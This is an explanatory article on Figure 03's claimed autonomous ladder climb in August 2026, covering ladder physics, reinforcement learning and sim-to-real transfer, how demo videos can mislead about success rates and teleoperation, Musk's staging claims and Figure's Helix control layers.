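# Figure 03's Autonomous Ladder Climb, August 2026

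## The robot, the company and why ladders are hard

On 1 August 2026, Brett Adcock, founder of the American robot maker Figure, posted a video of the company's Figure 03 humanoid climbing a short ladder and called the climb fully autonomous. Some press reports, including Geekweek Interia's *Przełom w robotyce. Robot humanoidalny wspina się po drabinie*, described it as the first such climb by a humanoid and also mentioned Figure's increase in production to one robot an hour, announced on 29 April. On 10 August, TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) noted that Figure had published no success rate or test conditions for the climb.

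Adcock founded Figure in 2022. The company builds humanoids, robots with two arms and two legs, on the theory that a machine shaped like a person can use buildings designed for people. It unveiled Figure 03, its third model, in October 2025. Figure lists the robot at 5 feet 8 inches (about 1.73 m) and 61 kg, with a payload of 20 kg.

The other hardware that matters on a ladder is the hands and cameras. Figure says in its launch post that the head cameras have a 60% wider field of view than before and a quarter of the delay, and that each palm has a camera for when the arm blocks the view from the head. The company's example is reaching into a cupboard, but gripping a rung poses much the same problem. The fingertips are soft and have touch sensors that detect forces as small as the weight of three grams, which helps the robot tell when a finger has touched the rung. Holding a body on a ladder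 takes forces thousands of times larger, and Figure doesn't say in the post how hard the hand can pull.

### How a robot learns a movement

The program that moves such a robot is called its policy, and is usually a trained neural network. Many times a second, it takes in the latest sensor readings and outputs a target position for each joint. Simpler motor controllers then drive the joints towards those targets. In *Robust Ladder Climbing with a Quadrupedal Robot*, Vogel, Baines and colleagues (2024) ran their policy 50 times a second and the motor controllers 400 times a second.

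Some of the readings are of the robot's own joint positions, motion and balance. This is proprioception, the sense that lets people keep track of their feet in a dark room. It works well on flat ground. Figure wrote in its April production post that its whole-body controller had until then relied on proprioception alone, so stairs and ramps required hand-tuned modes and an operator's help. The newer version also receives a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, built from the head cameras' images.

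Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. After each attempt, the policy receives a number, called the reward, for how well it did, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward has to be chosen with some care. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test in which a humanoid climbs a step ladder to change a light bulb, rewards height only when the robot reaches a new maximum, so bobbing up and down on the bottom rung adds nothing to that part of the reward. Height gain and the bonus for finishing each have a weight of 500, compared with 0.25 for keeping hands and feet in contact with the ladder, and the penalty for a fall is 200.

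Trial and error on a real ladder would wreck many robots, so the trials happen in simulation. Vogel and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. Running the resulting policy on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer. The transfer is zero-shot if the policy works without further training.

When a robot trained in simulation fails on a real ladder, the cause is usually something the simulator left out. Vogel and colleagues' four-legged robot climbed a real vertical ladder in two of three attempts; on the third, small standoffs on its underside, which the simulated robot lacked, struck the top rung. Engineers try to prevent such failures by randomly varying friction, mass and ladder shape during training, hoping that real conditions will resemble some of those variations. This helps with quantities they thought to vary, but does little about a part missing from the simulation.

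### Who is in control

A robot running a trained policy can still have a person controlling or supervising it, and robot videos are often unclear about this. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements remotely, typically with a headset and hand-held controllers. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out each step itself while a person watches and approves or corrects them. A fully autonomous robot does the task without anyone controlling, approving or correcting it.

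A robot can combine autonomous control and teleoperation in one job. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) describes a humanoid for nursing facilities that climbed a step ladder autonomously, turned on a switch in a breaker box under teleoperation, and then climbed down autonomously. *LadderMan* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a learned policy to take a small humanoid up the ladder and a person in a headset to move its arms once it is there. Both kinds of control can also run at the same time, as in the demonstration recordings for *Fiatlux*, where an operator steered the arms while software balanced the legs.

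A fully autonomous climb can still involve a lot of preparation. No one steered Vogel and colleagues' robot, but a motion-capture system in the room tracked the ladder's position for it, and the team measured the rungs and entered their size and spacing by hand. Adcock's description, if accurate, rules out a hidden operator but leaves open how much information the robot was given beforehand. humanoid.guide's *Figure 03 demonstrates autonomous ladder climbing in video* makes the related point that a single clip cannot show whether Figure had constrained the ladder and its surroundings for the test.

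### One climbing cycle

The robot finds the next rung, moves a hand to it, moves a foot, shifts its weight upwards and repeats the cycle until it reaches the top of the ladder. The order in which hands and feet change rungs is called the contact sequence, and it varies even among people. *Ladder Safety*, a study of how climbers move their limbs, distinguishes "two-beat" patterns, in which a hand and a foot move together, from "four-beat" patterns, in which each limb moves separately. Only four-beat patterns can keep three limbs on the ladder throughout the climb.

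Finding a rung is harder than finding a stair. Many walking robots build a height map, a picture of the ground as seen from above, which shows a staircase well. Vogel and colleagues note that a vertical ladder seen from above is a line. Depth cameras avoid this problem, but a rung is a thin bar with open space behind it, so a few missing pixels can erase it from the image. If the robot misjudges where the rung is, its hand can close beside it or its toe can hit it from below.

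When one hand lets go, the other hand alone has to keep the body from tipping backwards. Fingers hooked over a horizontal rung resist mechanically, whereas a hand around a vertical rail depends on friction. Armstrong, Ashton-Miller and colleagues found in *Development of Design Interventions for Preventing Falls from Fixed Ladders* (2008) that some strong people could hang their full weight from one hand on a one-inch steel rung, but few if any could do so from a rail. A robot hand built for dishes and laundry may or may not hook well, and a poor grip may go unnoticed until it has to bear weight.

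A stair tread supports most of the sole, even if the foot lands a few centimetres off, while a round ladder rung supports only a narrow strip. In *Kinematics and kinetics of the shoe during unexpected ladder slip events*, the rung met the shoe near the ball of the foot, and the shoe slid forward by an average of 28 mm. People seem to guard against slipping by testing the rung. Armstrong and colleagues measured a short plateau of light force before the foot took the full load, and their twelve climbers did not lift a foot unless both hands were on the ladder. A robot needs some equivalent, which is harder without sensors in its feet. The Unitree G1, the humanoid simulated in *Fiatlux*, has none, so its software has to estimate foot contact from the torque at the ankles.

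When a climber misses a foothold, their hands have to take more of the load. *Hand-rung forces after a ladder climbing perturbation* (2020) reports that when a rung was released under climbers' feet, average peak hand forces were between 46% and 84% of body weight, in some cases more than the person's grip could hold. If the same proportions applied to a 61 kg robot, its hands would have to withstand about 275 to 500 newtons, suddenly and probably at a bad angle. A robot that misplaces a foot on stairs can often take another quick step, but on a ladder it can step only on the rungs.

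Climbers shift their weight mostly with their legs. Armstrong and colleagues found peak foot forces of 94 to 100% of body weight, compared with 28 to 39% for the hands. The forces peak just after a limb takes hold and again just before it lets go, when a slip is most likely. The body also has to rise without swinging sideways or away from the ladder, because any swing adds to the load on whichever hand is holding.

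Repetition makes all of this worse. Zhao and colleagues list the build-up of small errors among the main reasons robots fall off ladders. If every limb movement succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, a climb of forty movements would succeed about 67% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a hand that lands slightly wrong makes the next foot more likely to land wrong too.

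Getting off at the top differs from the rest of the climb because the rungs end and the robot has to bring its body over an edge and go from climbing to standing. Vogel and colleagues' robot did this with a quick roll and a flick of one back leg, and the standoffs caught at the top rung. The separate climbing task in *Fiatlux* doesn't require the robot to step off. The robot succeeds once its pelvis is above 1.82 m on a 1.86 m ladder, close to the ladder horizontally and moving slower than 1.5 m/s, so a success there means less than one that ends on a platform.

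### The pull on the hands

A robot climbing stairs can also keep its centre of mass above its feet and leave its hands free. It can't do this on a vertical ladder, because the ladder is in the way and its body has to hang out behind the rungs.

Suppose the robot is standing still with both feet on one rung. Its weight W acts at a horizontal distance d behind that rung and tends to tip the robot backwards, with a turning effect of W·d. The hands, at a height h above the feet, pull horizontally with a total force F, and their turning effect is F·h. For the robot to stay put the two must balance:

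F = W·d / h

A 60 kg robot weighs about 590 N. If its centre of mass is 0.25 m out from its feet and its hands grip the ladder 1.2 m above them, the hands must pull with about 120 N, roughly the weight of 12 kg. These values are illustrative, not measurements of Figure 03. When one hand lets go, the other has to supply the whole pull. Halving the height of the grip above the feet doubles the pull. The feet press forwards against the rung with the same 120 N, which is the direction in which shoes slide when they slip.

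That pull is about a fifth of the robot's weight. In *An Ergonomic Analysis of the Ladder Climbing Activity*, Bloswick and Chaffin (1990) had ten men climb a ladder with force sensors in its rungs. When the ladder was vertical, the force on a hand peaked at nearly 30% of body weight. A moving climber should pull harder than the static figure, since the hands also do some lifting and the body speeds up and slows down. The simple formula therefore seems roughly right but somewhat low.

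When the ladder leans away from the climber, the upper rungs and the body move forward, bringing the centre of mass in over the feet. If the body stays 0.25 m from the ladder, with its centre of mass 0.9 m up along it and the hands 1.2 m up, the distance d at an inclination θ is 0.25·sin θ − 0.9·cos θ. The pull, now at right angles to the ladder, is W·d/1.2.

| Inclination | Distance d | Pull on the hands |
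|---|---|---|
| 90° (vertical) | 0.25 m | about 120 N |
| 80° | 0.09 m | about 44 N |
| 75° | 0.01 m | about 4 N |
| 70° | −0.07 m | none; the robot leans on the ladder with about 36 N |

The exact angle at which the pull disappears depends on the posture assumed, and a real climber won't hold exactly the same posture at every angle. But measurements on people show the same trend. Bloswick and Chaffin found that average effort at the elbow fell from 33% of a climber's maximum strength on a vertical ladder to 4% on one leaning 20° from vertical (a 70° inclination). Some of the load shifted to the ankles, where effort rose from 30% to nearly 50%.

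Inclination accounted for 47% of the variation in average hand force in that experiment, while rung spacing, climbing speed and direction accounted for about 1%. Spacing still matters, mainly because of reach, and it matters more for a 1.3 m robot like the G1 than for one as tall as Figure 03. But a comparison of two ladder climbs that omits the angle ignores a major influence on how hard the robot had to hold on.

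The three real ladders that Zhao and colleagues used were inclined at between 64.8° and 69.2°. By this reckoning, a robot barely needs to grip at those angles, and they say their policy does not yet extend to vertical ladders. Vogel and colleagues covered inclinations from 70° to 90° with a robot that had purpose-built hooks for feet. Figure has not given the inclination of the ladder in its video.

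## What the August video shows

The public record of the climb lacks many details, including the ladder's angle. Adcock posted the clip on X with a single claim, which humanoid.guide quotes: "F.03 [Figure 03] can now climb a ladder, fully autonomous." That sentence and the footage are nearly all the first-hand evidence. Most of what the press added came from older material about the robot.

### The clip

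Published descriptions agree that the robot takes hold of a ladder and climbs it without visible help. TechRepublic describes the ladder as short and the climb as slow and controlled. Geekweek Interia describes the robot's movement as quite deft. It also ran a press picture of the robot in front of a metal structure that, according to the caption, resembles an industrial ladder. The three outlets give few other details.

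| Detail | What the reports establish |
|---|---|
| Posting | 1 August 2026, on Adcock's X account |
| Length of the clip | Unknown |
| Ladder | Short, and metal if the press picture shows the same one; height and number of rungs unknown |
| Approach | Unknown whether the robot walked up to the ladder or started at its foot |
| Grip | The hands grip the ladder; unknown whether by the rungs or the rails |
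| Pace | Slow and controlled; time per rung unknown |
| Top of the ladder | Unknown whether the robot stepped off or climbed back down |
| Tether or spotter | No visible human help; no mention of a tether either way |
| Cuts and playback speed | Unknown |

The ladder's height matters because each rung adds about four limb movements, so the same controller would look less reliable on a tall ladder, such as one on the side of a storage tank, than on a short one. At the 99% success rate per movement assumed earlier, the robot would climb four rungs in about 85% of attempts and twenty rungs in about 45%.

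At a slow pace, the body barely accelerates, so the hands carry little more than the static pull, and the robot has time to check each rung before putting its weight on it. But each one-handed hold lasts longer, and electric motors heat up while they hold a load. If Figure sped up the footage, which none of the reports suggests or rules out, the real climb was even slower.

An unbroken shot would at least show that the robot climbed from the first rung to the last visible one in a single attempt. If there is a cut in the middle, the lower and upper halves of the climb could come from different attempts.

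A slack safety line would not support the robot during the climb, but it would catch a fall and let the engineers try again within a few minutes. Knowing whether the robot was tethered would therefore help indicate how many attempts came before the one in the video.

If the clip ends with the robot still on the rungs, it doesn't show the dismount at the top, where Vogel and colleagues' four-legged robot failed in one of its three attempts.

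### How the story spread

Interesting Engineering, a technology news site, wrote about the post, and humanoid.guide, which covers the humanoid industry, based its report on that article. The two articles added a good deal of background. Some AI researchers had called the clip "good progress", according to humanoid.guide, and Figure had recently upgraded System 0, the software layer that handles balance and whole-body movement. The articles also added the production figures, which have no bearing on how well the robot climbs.

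humanoid.guide also mentions a separate post in which Adcock called wheeled robots "an utter dead end". That may help to explain why Figure chose a ladder, since a robot on wheels can't climb one. As the site points out, though, the clip doesn't settle whether legs are worth having in a factory, where a simpler machine might do.

Geekweek Interia's article, online by 4 August, made the strongest claim by calling the climb a first. Adcock does not claim this in the quoted sentence, and his "now" only compares Figure 03 with its own earlier abilities. The Polish article also reports the autonomy as fact, whereas humanoid.guide attributes it to the company and adds that nobody has independently verified the demonstration.

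TechRepublic's version of 10 August, which first ran on its sister site eWeek, is more careful about reliability but contains a fuller denial of human control than Adcock's sentence does. It reports that, according to Figure, the robot used Helix, the company's AI control software, without remote control or a scripted sequence. The article doesn't quote anyone or say where Figure made the statement. But humanoid.guide says that Figure had not disclosed which control software ran in the clip. Both could be roughly right if Figure named Helix without explaining how it produced the climb.

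In another version of the story, Adcock said there was no teleoperation and no pre-mapped path. Neither phrase is in the sentence humanoid.guide quotes, and none of these three outlets attributes them to him. He may have written them in a reply or another post, but without a source, they are better read as someone's interpretation of "fully autonomous".

The gloss changes the claim. "No teleoperation" follows from "fully autonomous" if Adcock used the words in their ordinary sense, but "no pre-mapped path" doesn't. Vogel and colleagues' robot, for example, operated without anyone steering it but had been given detailed information in advance. Adding "no pre-mapped path" means claiming that the robot found the rungs itself, which is harder and would be a more interesting result.

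The account of System 0 also changed as other outlets repeated it. In the passage of its April post on training and transfer to real robots, Figure wrote that a policy trained on simulated staircases could now climb real ones. In humanoid.guide's and TechRepublic's summaries of the upgrade, the company's claim covered ladders as well. Including ladders makes the August climb look like the expected product of a system Figure had already described, which it may have been, but the April passage doesn't establish that. Engineers could have trained a separate policy for the ladder, or adapted the stair policy with a lot of extra work.

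None of the three articles is by someone who reports seeing the robot climb in person. All three are based on Adcock's post and other company statements, so reading several gives no more confirmation than reading one.

### What Figure left out

The most important missing number is the count of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Without a record of falls, viewers also can't tell how the robot behaves when a hand misses. humanoid.guide lists further gaps, including speed, payload and power draw. TechRepublic asks how the robot would manage while carrying equipment or in bad weather. These are fair questions about a machine meant for maintenance work, since workers often carry tools up ladders.

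A toolbag on the robot's back would pull it away from the ladder as well as adding to the load on its motors. With the figures used earlier for a vertical ladder, a 10 kg load half a metre out from the feet would increase the robot's weight by about a sixth and the pull by about a third, adding about 41 N to the original 120 N or so.

Figure hasn't said how many different ladders the robot has climbed, or whether its training included this ladder or a simulated copy of it. Adcock's sentence is compatible with several possibilities. The engineers might have built an exact replica of the ladder in simulation, trained the robot on thousands of random ladders among which this one was fairly typical, or kept ladders of this shape out of training and used this one as a test. Only the last would show much about how well the robot climbs ladders it wasn't trained on.

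The company sometimes publishes more. On 17 September, Adcock (2026) posted about four hours of footage of household work in 30 rented homes, with a link to a detailed write-up, and Figure reported how many of those trials succeeded and failed. Nothing comparable came with the ladder clip. Figure may simply have had few runs to count, since "can now" suggests that the ability was new.

### What one success can show

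If the footage is genuine and no taut line held the robot up, this single successful climb shows that Figure 03's hands can hold on to that ladder, its motors are strong enough to lift its body, and its arms and legs can reach from rung to rung without getting in each other's way. This is true even if a person was steering the robot. If no one was, the climb also shows that Figure has a control policy that can complete the sequence of hand and foot contacts on at least one ladder.

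It shows very little about how often the robot succeeds, because companies choose which attempts to post. If a robot succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a robot succeeds on 20% of its attempts, a team that films ten attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one successful clip to post.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
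|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A video of a successful climb is weaker evidence of the robot's reliability if Figure chose it from several attempts. A viewer might start out thinking that a 90% success rate and a 20% success rate are equally likely. If Figure had committed to making one attempt and posting the result whatever happened, a success would raise the probability of the 90% rate from 50% to 82%. If Figure made ten attempts and posted the best, the same footage would raise it to only 53%.

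This calculation may slightly underestimate how reliable the robot was on 1 August. It treats the attempts as repeats of the same experiment, but engineers usually change something after a failure, so the final attempt may have had a much better chance than the earlier ones. Falls without a safety line are also expensive, which gives a team some reason to wait for good simulation results before trying the real ladder. These are guesses about how Figure worked, though, and the video doesn't help to check them.

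Repeated runs would quickly strengthen the evidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in a single pre-announced attempt would rule out only success rates below 5%, while ten successes in a row would rule out rates below about 74%. It would take 29 in a row to show that the robot succeeds more than 90% of the time, and 299 to show more than 99%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nobody leaves out failures. The result would apply only to the kind of ladder tested, which is why humanoid.guide asks for varied ladder geometry as well as repeated runs.

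### Seeing a robot without seeing who controls it

Counting attempts wouldn't show whether the robot was autonomous, because its joints move in much the same way whether a policy or a remote operator sets their target positions.

People have exploited this for a long time. *2027——人形机器人“电影宣发”大撞车之年* (斯马克开源, 2026), an essay on robot demonstrations, discusses the chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen presented in the 1770s. Kempelen opened its doors to let the audience inspect real clockwork, but a person hidden in a compartment below the board played the chess.

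The same essay describes Klatu, a household robot that a New Jersey company called Quasar Industries promoted in the late 1970s for $4,000. It supposedly mowed lawns, washed dishes and held conversations. People kept asking researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's AI laboratory why its speech recognition was so much better than theirs, so four people went to see it in a Pittsburgh department store. About ten feet from the robot, they noticed a man in a blue suit who had his hand to his mouth and talked whenever the robot talked.

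They caught him because they were in the room and could look away from the robot, while someone watching a video can see only what the camera shows. None of this is evidence that Figure staged the ladder climb, and no report accuses it of doing so. But the coverage relies on the absence of a visible operator, which is weak evidence of autonomy because Figure chose the frame and has an interest in the result.

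斯马克开源 also sees a problem in companies' incentive to release short films of things that work. Showing a robot early exposes its weaknesses, but waiting may mean missing the chance to raise money.

### Musk's charge and the apple

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid called Optimus, had made the accusation in general terms before the ladder clip appeared. On an earnings call in July, according to IT之家's *马斯克：当前网络爆红的人形机器人演示都是远程遥控或剧本* (2026), he said the humanoid demonstrations that had gone viral were either scripted or remotely controlled, and predicted that Optimus would be the first humanoid able to do general tasks.

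Musk returned to the subject on 10 October, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克：复杂的机器人演示几乎都是预先编排好的，那不是真正的AI* (2026). He argued that almost all complex demonstrations were arranged in advance, and that real AI had to cope with situations it had not seen. He also spoke of people operating the robots on the spot by remote control, according to 中国蓝新闻's *马斯克称演示机器人是预编排不是真AI* (2026).

At the TomorrowX Summit on 18 November, Musk again described most humanoid demonstrations as staged and pre-programmed. This time he gave an example, saying that a robot asked to pick up an apple from a table might not find it if someone then moved the table. This version of the criticism drew a reply.

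Five days later Adcock posted a 41-second clip. *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (快科技, 2026) describes a Figure 03 picking up an apple on instruction and putting it back. Someone then moves the table and asks for the apple again, and the robot walks to the table's new position and picks up the apple. Adcock called the performance "zero shot and fully autonomous" (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Leader spotlight*, 2026). Zero-shot here means the robot had no training specific to the scene.

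The clip is reasonable evidence against scripting. A robot replaying a recorded movement would reach for where the apple used to be. Figure could have scripted the footage by rehearsing the second table position too, but that seems like more work than using the robot's cameras.

Adapting to a moved table does not rule out remote control, because a person watching through the robot's cameras would see that the table had moved and steer accordingly. Musk's example was therefore a better test for scripting than for remote control. He had treated the two accusations as one since July, but they need different tests.

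Adcock also may not have staged the scene Musk had in mind. Müller points out in *Figure AI* that Musk didn't specify whether the robot is already moving when the table shifts. In the clip, the table moves between two requests, so a robot could pass by looking at the room again whenever it receives an instruction. If the table moved while the robot was reaching for the apple, the robot would have to keep looking and correct its reach as it moved. That would be a harder test and probably a better guide to how it would do in a busy kitchen.

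As with the ladder clip, Figure may have chosen the best of several takes, though the problem is milder here. Dropping an apple does no harm, and ten 41-second takes would fit into seven minutes. 快科技 concludes that the clip can neither show that the robot copes with every unfamiliar setting nor independently verify its autonomy. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that nobody has independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations.

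Musk is not a neutral judge of a competitor's robots, and Müller finds his complaint somewhat ironic given Tesla's own history of supposedly autonomous demonstrations. Musk has promised to show what Optimus can do within a month or two. If that is another short video from the manufacturer, viewers will have the same trouble with it.

The equivalent of moving the table would be to change the ladder's angle by a few degrees, or use one with different rung spacing, just before the robot starts. A replayed movement would then very likely miss a rung. To rule out remote control, an observer could cut the robot's wireless link before the climb, provided that its policy runs onboard. Figure already has the robot and the ladder together, so neither test would take long to arrange.

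## What Figure has published about how Helix controls the robot

Figure's 2025 post introducing Helix, its AI control software, titled *Helix*, said the software ran entirely on small graphics processors inside the robot. Since that first version didn't need a wireless link, cutting the link would be a fair test of Helix. For the next version, Figure mentions onboard sensors, which doesn't necessarily mean that the computing happens onboard too.

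The first Helix controlled only the upper body, from the head and torso down to the fingers. By the time of Figure's *Project Go-Big*, Helix could also steer the robot around a room, but only through velocity commands, which set how fast the robot should move forwards and sideways and how fast it should turn. Such commands can bring a robot to the foot of a ladder, but they can't specify where to place each foot, such as the left foot on the third rung.

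Helix 02 added direct control of the legs. Figure released it on 27 January 2026 (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the main demonstration, a four-minute run in which the robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher. It performed 61 separate actions, about one every four seconds. With its hands full, it shut a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure says that no one intervened but doesn't say how many attempts it took, so the footage, like the ladder clip, may show a successful run selected from several attempts.

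### The three layers

Figure calls Helix 02 a single neural system, but it has three layers that run at very different speeds.

System 2 is the slowest. In the first Helix it was a vision-language model, a neural network that other developers had trained on images and text from the internet. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". It outputs a latent vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the robot should do next.

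System 1 combines that vector with the latest sensor readings and works out where every joint should go. In the first Helix, those readings were camera images and the positions of the wrists and fingers. Helix 02 adds images from the palm cameras, touch readings from the fingertips and proprioception from the whole body.

System 0, which was new in Helix 02, turns those joint targets into motor commands while keeping the robot upright. Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The line count gives some idea of how much manual engineering went into the old controller, but not of how much better the new one balances.

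| Layer | Output | Updates per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Latent vector | 7 to 9 in the first Helix | 7 billion in the first Helix |
| System 1 | Target for every joint | 200 | 80 million in the first Helix |
| System 0 | Motor commands | 1,000 | 10 million |

The Helix 02 post doesn't give a new speed for System 2 or new sizes for Systems 1 and 2, so those entries may be out of date.

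One of the instructions Figure lists is "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups." System 2 has to find the rack and the cups in the camera image and encode the goal as a vector. If System 2 still runs at 7 to 9 updates a second, System 1 uses the same vector for 22 to 29 of its own updates. In each update, System 1 compares the hand's position with the cup's and issues new targets for the arm. It also issues targets for the legs and torso, since reaching forwards shifts the robot's weight.

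Each set of targets lasts five milliseconds, and System 0 sends five commands to the motors in that time. When the hand lifts the cup, the extra weight pulls the arm down slightly and tips the body forwards. System 0 receives data on the joints and the motion of the robot's base, so it can start correcting at the ankles and hips before the next targets arrive.

The difference in speed would matter even more on a ladder. If the robot lost its hold completely, its body would drop about 0.1 mm in the five milliseconds between two System 1 updates. It would drop almost 8 cm in the eighth of a second between two System 2 updates, so System 2 could do little about a slip except decide what to try afterwards. Motors and sensors also add delays, so the robot would react more slowly than these update rates suggest.

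In the January design, the fingertip sensors feed System 1 but not System 0. If a finger began to slide off a rung, System 1 would receive the touch signal first. The slip would affect System 0's input only when System 1 sent new targets or the joints and body began to move. The delay would probably be short, but a secure grip still depends on both layers, whereas a robot on flat ground can correct its balance mostly using System 0.

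Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people teleoperating robots. It used another AI model to generate an instruction that might have produced each clip. System 1 learned to reproduce the operator's movements, and the training also adjusted System 2 to make its vectors more useful to System 1. Because System 2 lags behind System 1 on the real robot, Figure built the same lag into the training.

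This method suits tasks with towels and cups, because an operator can demonstrate them hundreds of times and mistakes do little harm. It doesn't suit ladder climbing, because an operator would have to steer four limbs at once without feeling how firmly the robot's hands were holding, and any bad demonstration could end in a fall. Training on video of people climbing would avoid that danger. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure reported that Helix had learned to navigate from human video alone, but it had learned to output only velocity commands. Simulation looks like the easier way to teach ladder climbing.

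### Learning balance from recordings of people

Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. Engineers usually write a separate reward for each skill. A walking reward might give points for moving at the requested speed and deduct them for falling or wasting energy. A climbing reward needs other terms, such as the height gain and limb contacts in *Fiatlux*. Someone has to choose the terms and their weights for each new skill, and a policy can learn a strange-looking movement that scores well.

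Figure trained System 0 on a single task, copying human movement. It retargeted more than 1,000 hours of recordings, converting people's joint movements into movements for a body with the robot's proportions. The simulated robot then tried to follow the retargeted recordings without falling over.

Figure hasn't published its reward formula. Researchers often use something like

reward = exp(−k · Σ(qᵢ − rᵢ)²)

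where qᵢ is the angle of joint i on the simulated robot, rᵢ is the angle of the same joint in the recording at that moment, and k sets how strict the comparison is. Take a robot with 30 joints and k = 2. If every joint is 0.05 radians off, or about 3°, the reward is 0.86 out of a possible 1. If every joint is 0.2 radians off, it falls to 0.09. The formula stays the same whether the person in the recording is walking, crouching or reaching for a shelf.

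The recordings contain positions but not forces. A robot that replayed them would soon topple, because its weight is distributed differently from a person's. The policy learns by trial and error which forces keep the robot upright and close to the recorded movement. On the real robot, the policy follows targets from System 1 instead of a recording.

A university project gives some independent support for the idea that one policy can cover many movements. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* describes BFM-Zero, a controller that lets humanoids box, dribble a ball, dance and regain their balance after a push. However, the robots do all of this on the floor, and none of it requires them to hang from their hands.

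A policy trained by copying is worse at movements that don't resemble its recordings. Figure describes its collection as large and diverse, and mentions walking, turning, crouching and reaching, but doesn't say whether anyone in the recordings climbs a ladder. If even one of the thousand hours showed people climbing at a rung a second, System 0 would have had 3,600 rungs to copy.

Climbing recordings would also be harder to use than walking ones. Suppose a person 1.85 m tall climbs a ladder with rungs 30 cm apart, and the software scales the movement down for the 1.73 m robot. The recorded reach of 30 cm shrinks to 28 cm. A step 2 cm short does no harm on a flat floor, but on a ladder 2 cm is most of the thickness of a one-inch rung. The engineers would have to adjust the recording for each rung spacing so that the hands and feet landed on the rungs, or let the policy depart from the recording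 to reach the rungs.

Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel, nearly 50 times the 4,096 that Vogel and colleagues used for their ladder-climbing quadruped. One hour of simulated time in all of Figure's environments adds up to about 23 years of experience. That helps a policy that learns by trial and error, but the number of environments doesn't show how varied they were, and a robot trained only on flat floors would learn very little about climbing rungs.

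Figure varied the simulated physics when it trained System 0, a technique known as domain randomisation. It had already used the technique in a walking controller for its previous robot, Figure 02. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* reports that Figure trained thousands of virtual humanoids with different physical parameters, then ran the policy on real robots without further tuning. The company doesn't list the quantities it varied for System 0. For climbing, the most important would probably be the friction between hand and rung and the strength of the fingers, neither of which matters much for walking.

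### Cameras for System 0

In January, only the upper two layers received camera images. System 1 could use them to aim a foot at the dishwasher door, but System 0 had no information about the ground ahead. On 29 April, in a post mostly about production, Figure described how it had added vision to System 0.

Colour images from the head cameras first go through a stereo model. Stereo vision compares two views of the same scene taken from slightly different positions. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and the size of the shift gives its distance:

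Z = f·B / s

Here Z is the distance, f is the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B is the gap between them and s is the shift in pixels. Figure hasn't published f or B for its cameras. If the focal length is 600 pixels and the gap is 6 cm, an object 3 m away shifts by 12 pixels, and an error of one pixel puts it about 25 cm too near or too far. At half a metre the shift is 72 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the distance by about 7 mm. So a robot can see roughly where a staircase is from across the room, and locate the next step accurately once it is close.

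The stereo model combines these distances into a 3D representation of the surroundings, which System 0 receives along with its proprioception. Figure trained this version by reinforcement learning on thousands of randomised terrains. A program generated simulated staircases for the stair training. The same network then climbed real stairs under varying lighting.

Figure calls the transfer zero-shot, by which it means that the robot climbed real stairs without training on them, calibration for the new setting or adjustment by an operator. The robot had already practised on a great many simulated staircases, but moving to real ones is still a considerable result because a vision policy has to cope with glare, shadows and errors in the estimated distances. Figure hasn't said how many staircases it tried or how often the robot stumbled, which makes the result harder to judge.

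The company doesn't mention Systems 1 and 2 in its account of the stairs, so it is unclear what command made the robot climb. System 2 could have received a spoken instruction, or an operator could have sent a direction and a speed while System 0 placed the feet. It is also unclear what happens when System 1 sends leg targets for a level floor but System 0's 3D representation contains a step. System 0 must have some way to depart from those targets, because following them exactly would drive the robot's toes into the riser.

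### From stairs to rungs

Figure's post doesn't mention physical ladders, although some outlets added them to the company's April claims. The word appears only in "fallback ladders", Figure's name for software steps that let a robot reduce its performance or recover safely after a fault.

Figure makes a broader claim at the end of its passage on stairs: "Stairs are the demonstration; the underlying capability is general." The sentence before it refers to the architecture, by which Figure means a policy that receives a picture of its surroundings, controls the whole body, and transfers directly from simulation to the robot. An architecture can be general in this sense even if the trained network can so far climb only stairs. Figure reports that the same network weights worked on simulated and real staircases, but doesn't report that they worked on anything with rungs.

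How easily the system would extend to ladders depends partly on the form of its 3D representation. A height map would work for stairs but not for a vertical ladder. A representation that can hold several surfaces above the same point would work for both. Figure's phrase, "a 3D representation of the world around the robot", sounds more like the second kind, but engineers sometimes describe height maps in similar terms.

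Rungs are also usually harder than stairs for stereo vision. If the two cameras sit side by side, the stereo model estimates distance from the sideways shift between their images. A plain horizontal bar looks much the same after a small sideways shift, so the middle of a rung gives little information about its distance. The ends, where the rung meets the rails, are easier to match, as are scratches, bolts and anti-slip ridges. A stair has a horizontal edge too, but the tread behind it often has grain or dirt that the model can match. A neural stereo model can learn to estimate the distance to the middle of a rung from its ends if its training images included enough thin bars.

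Once the robot is on the ladder, its arms and chest block much of the head cameras' downward view. The feet need rungs that the cameras passed several movements earlier, so the software has to store the rungs' positions or work them out from a regular spacing. A robot on stairs has a milder version of this problem when its trailing foot leaves the cameras' view. Figure doesn't say how long the 3D representation keeps objects after they leave view. The palm cameras could help the hands find the next rung, but Figure describes them as an input to System 1 and names only the head cameras as the source of System 0's 3D representation.

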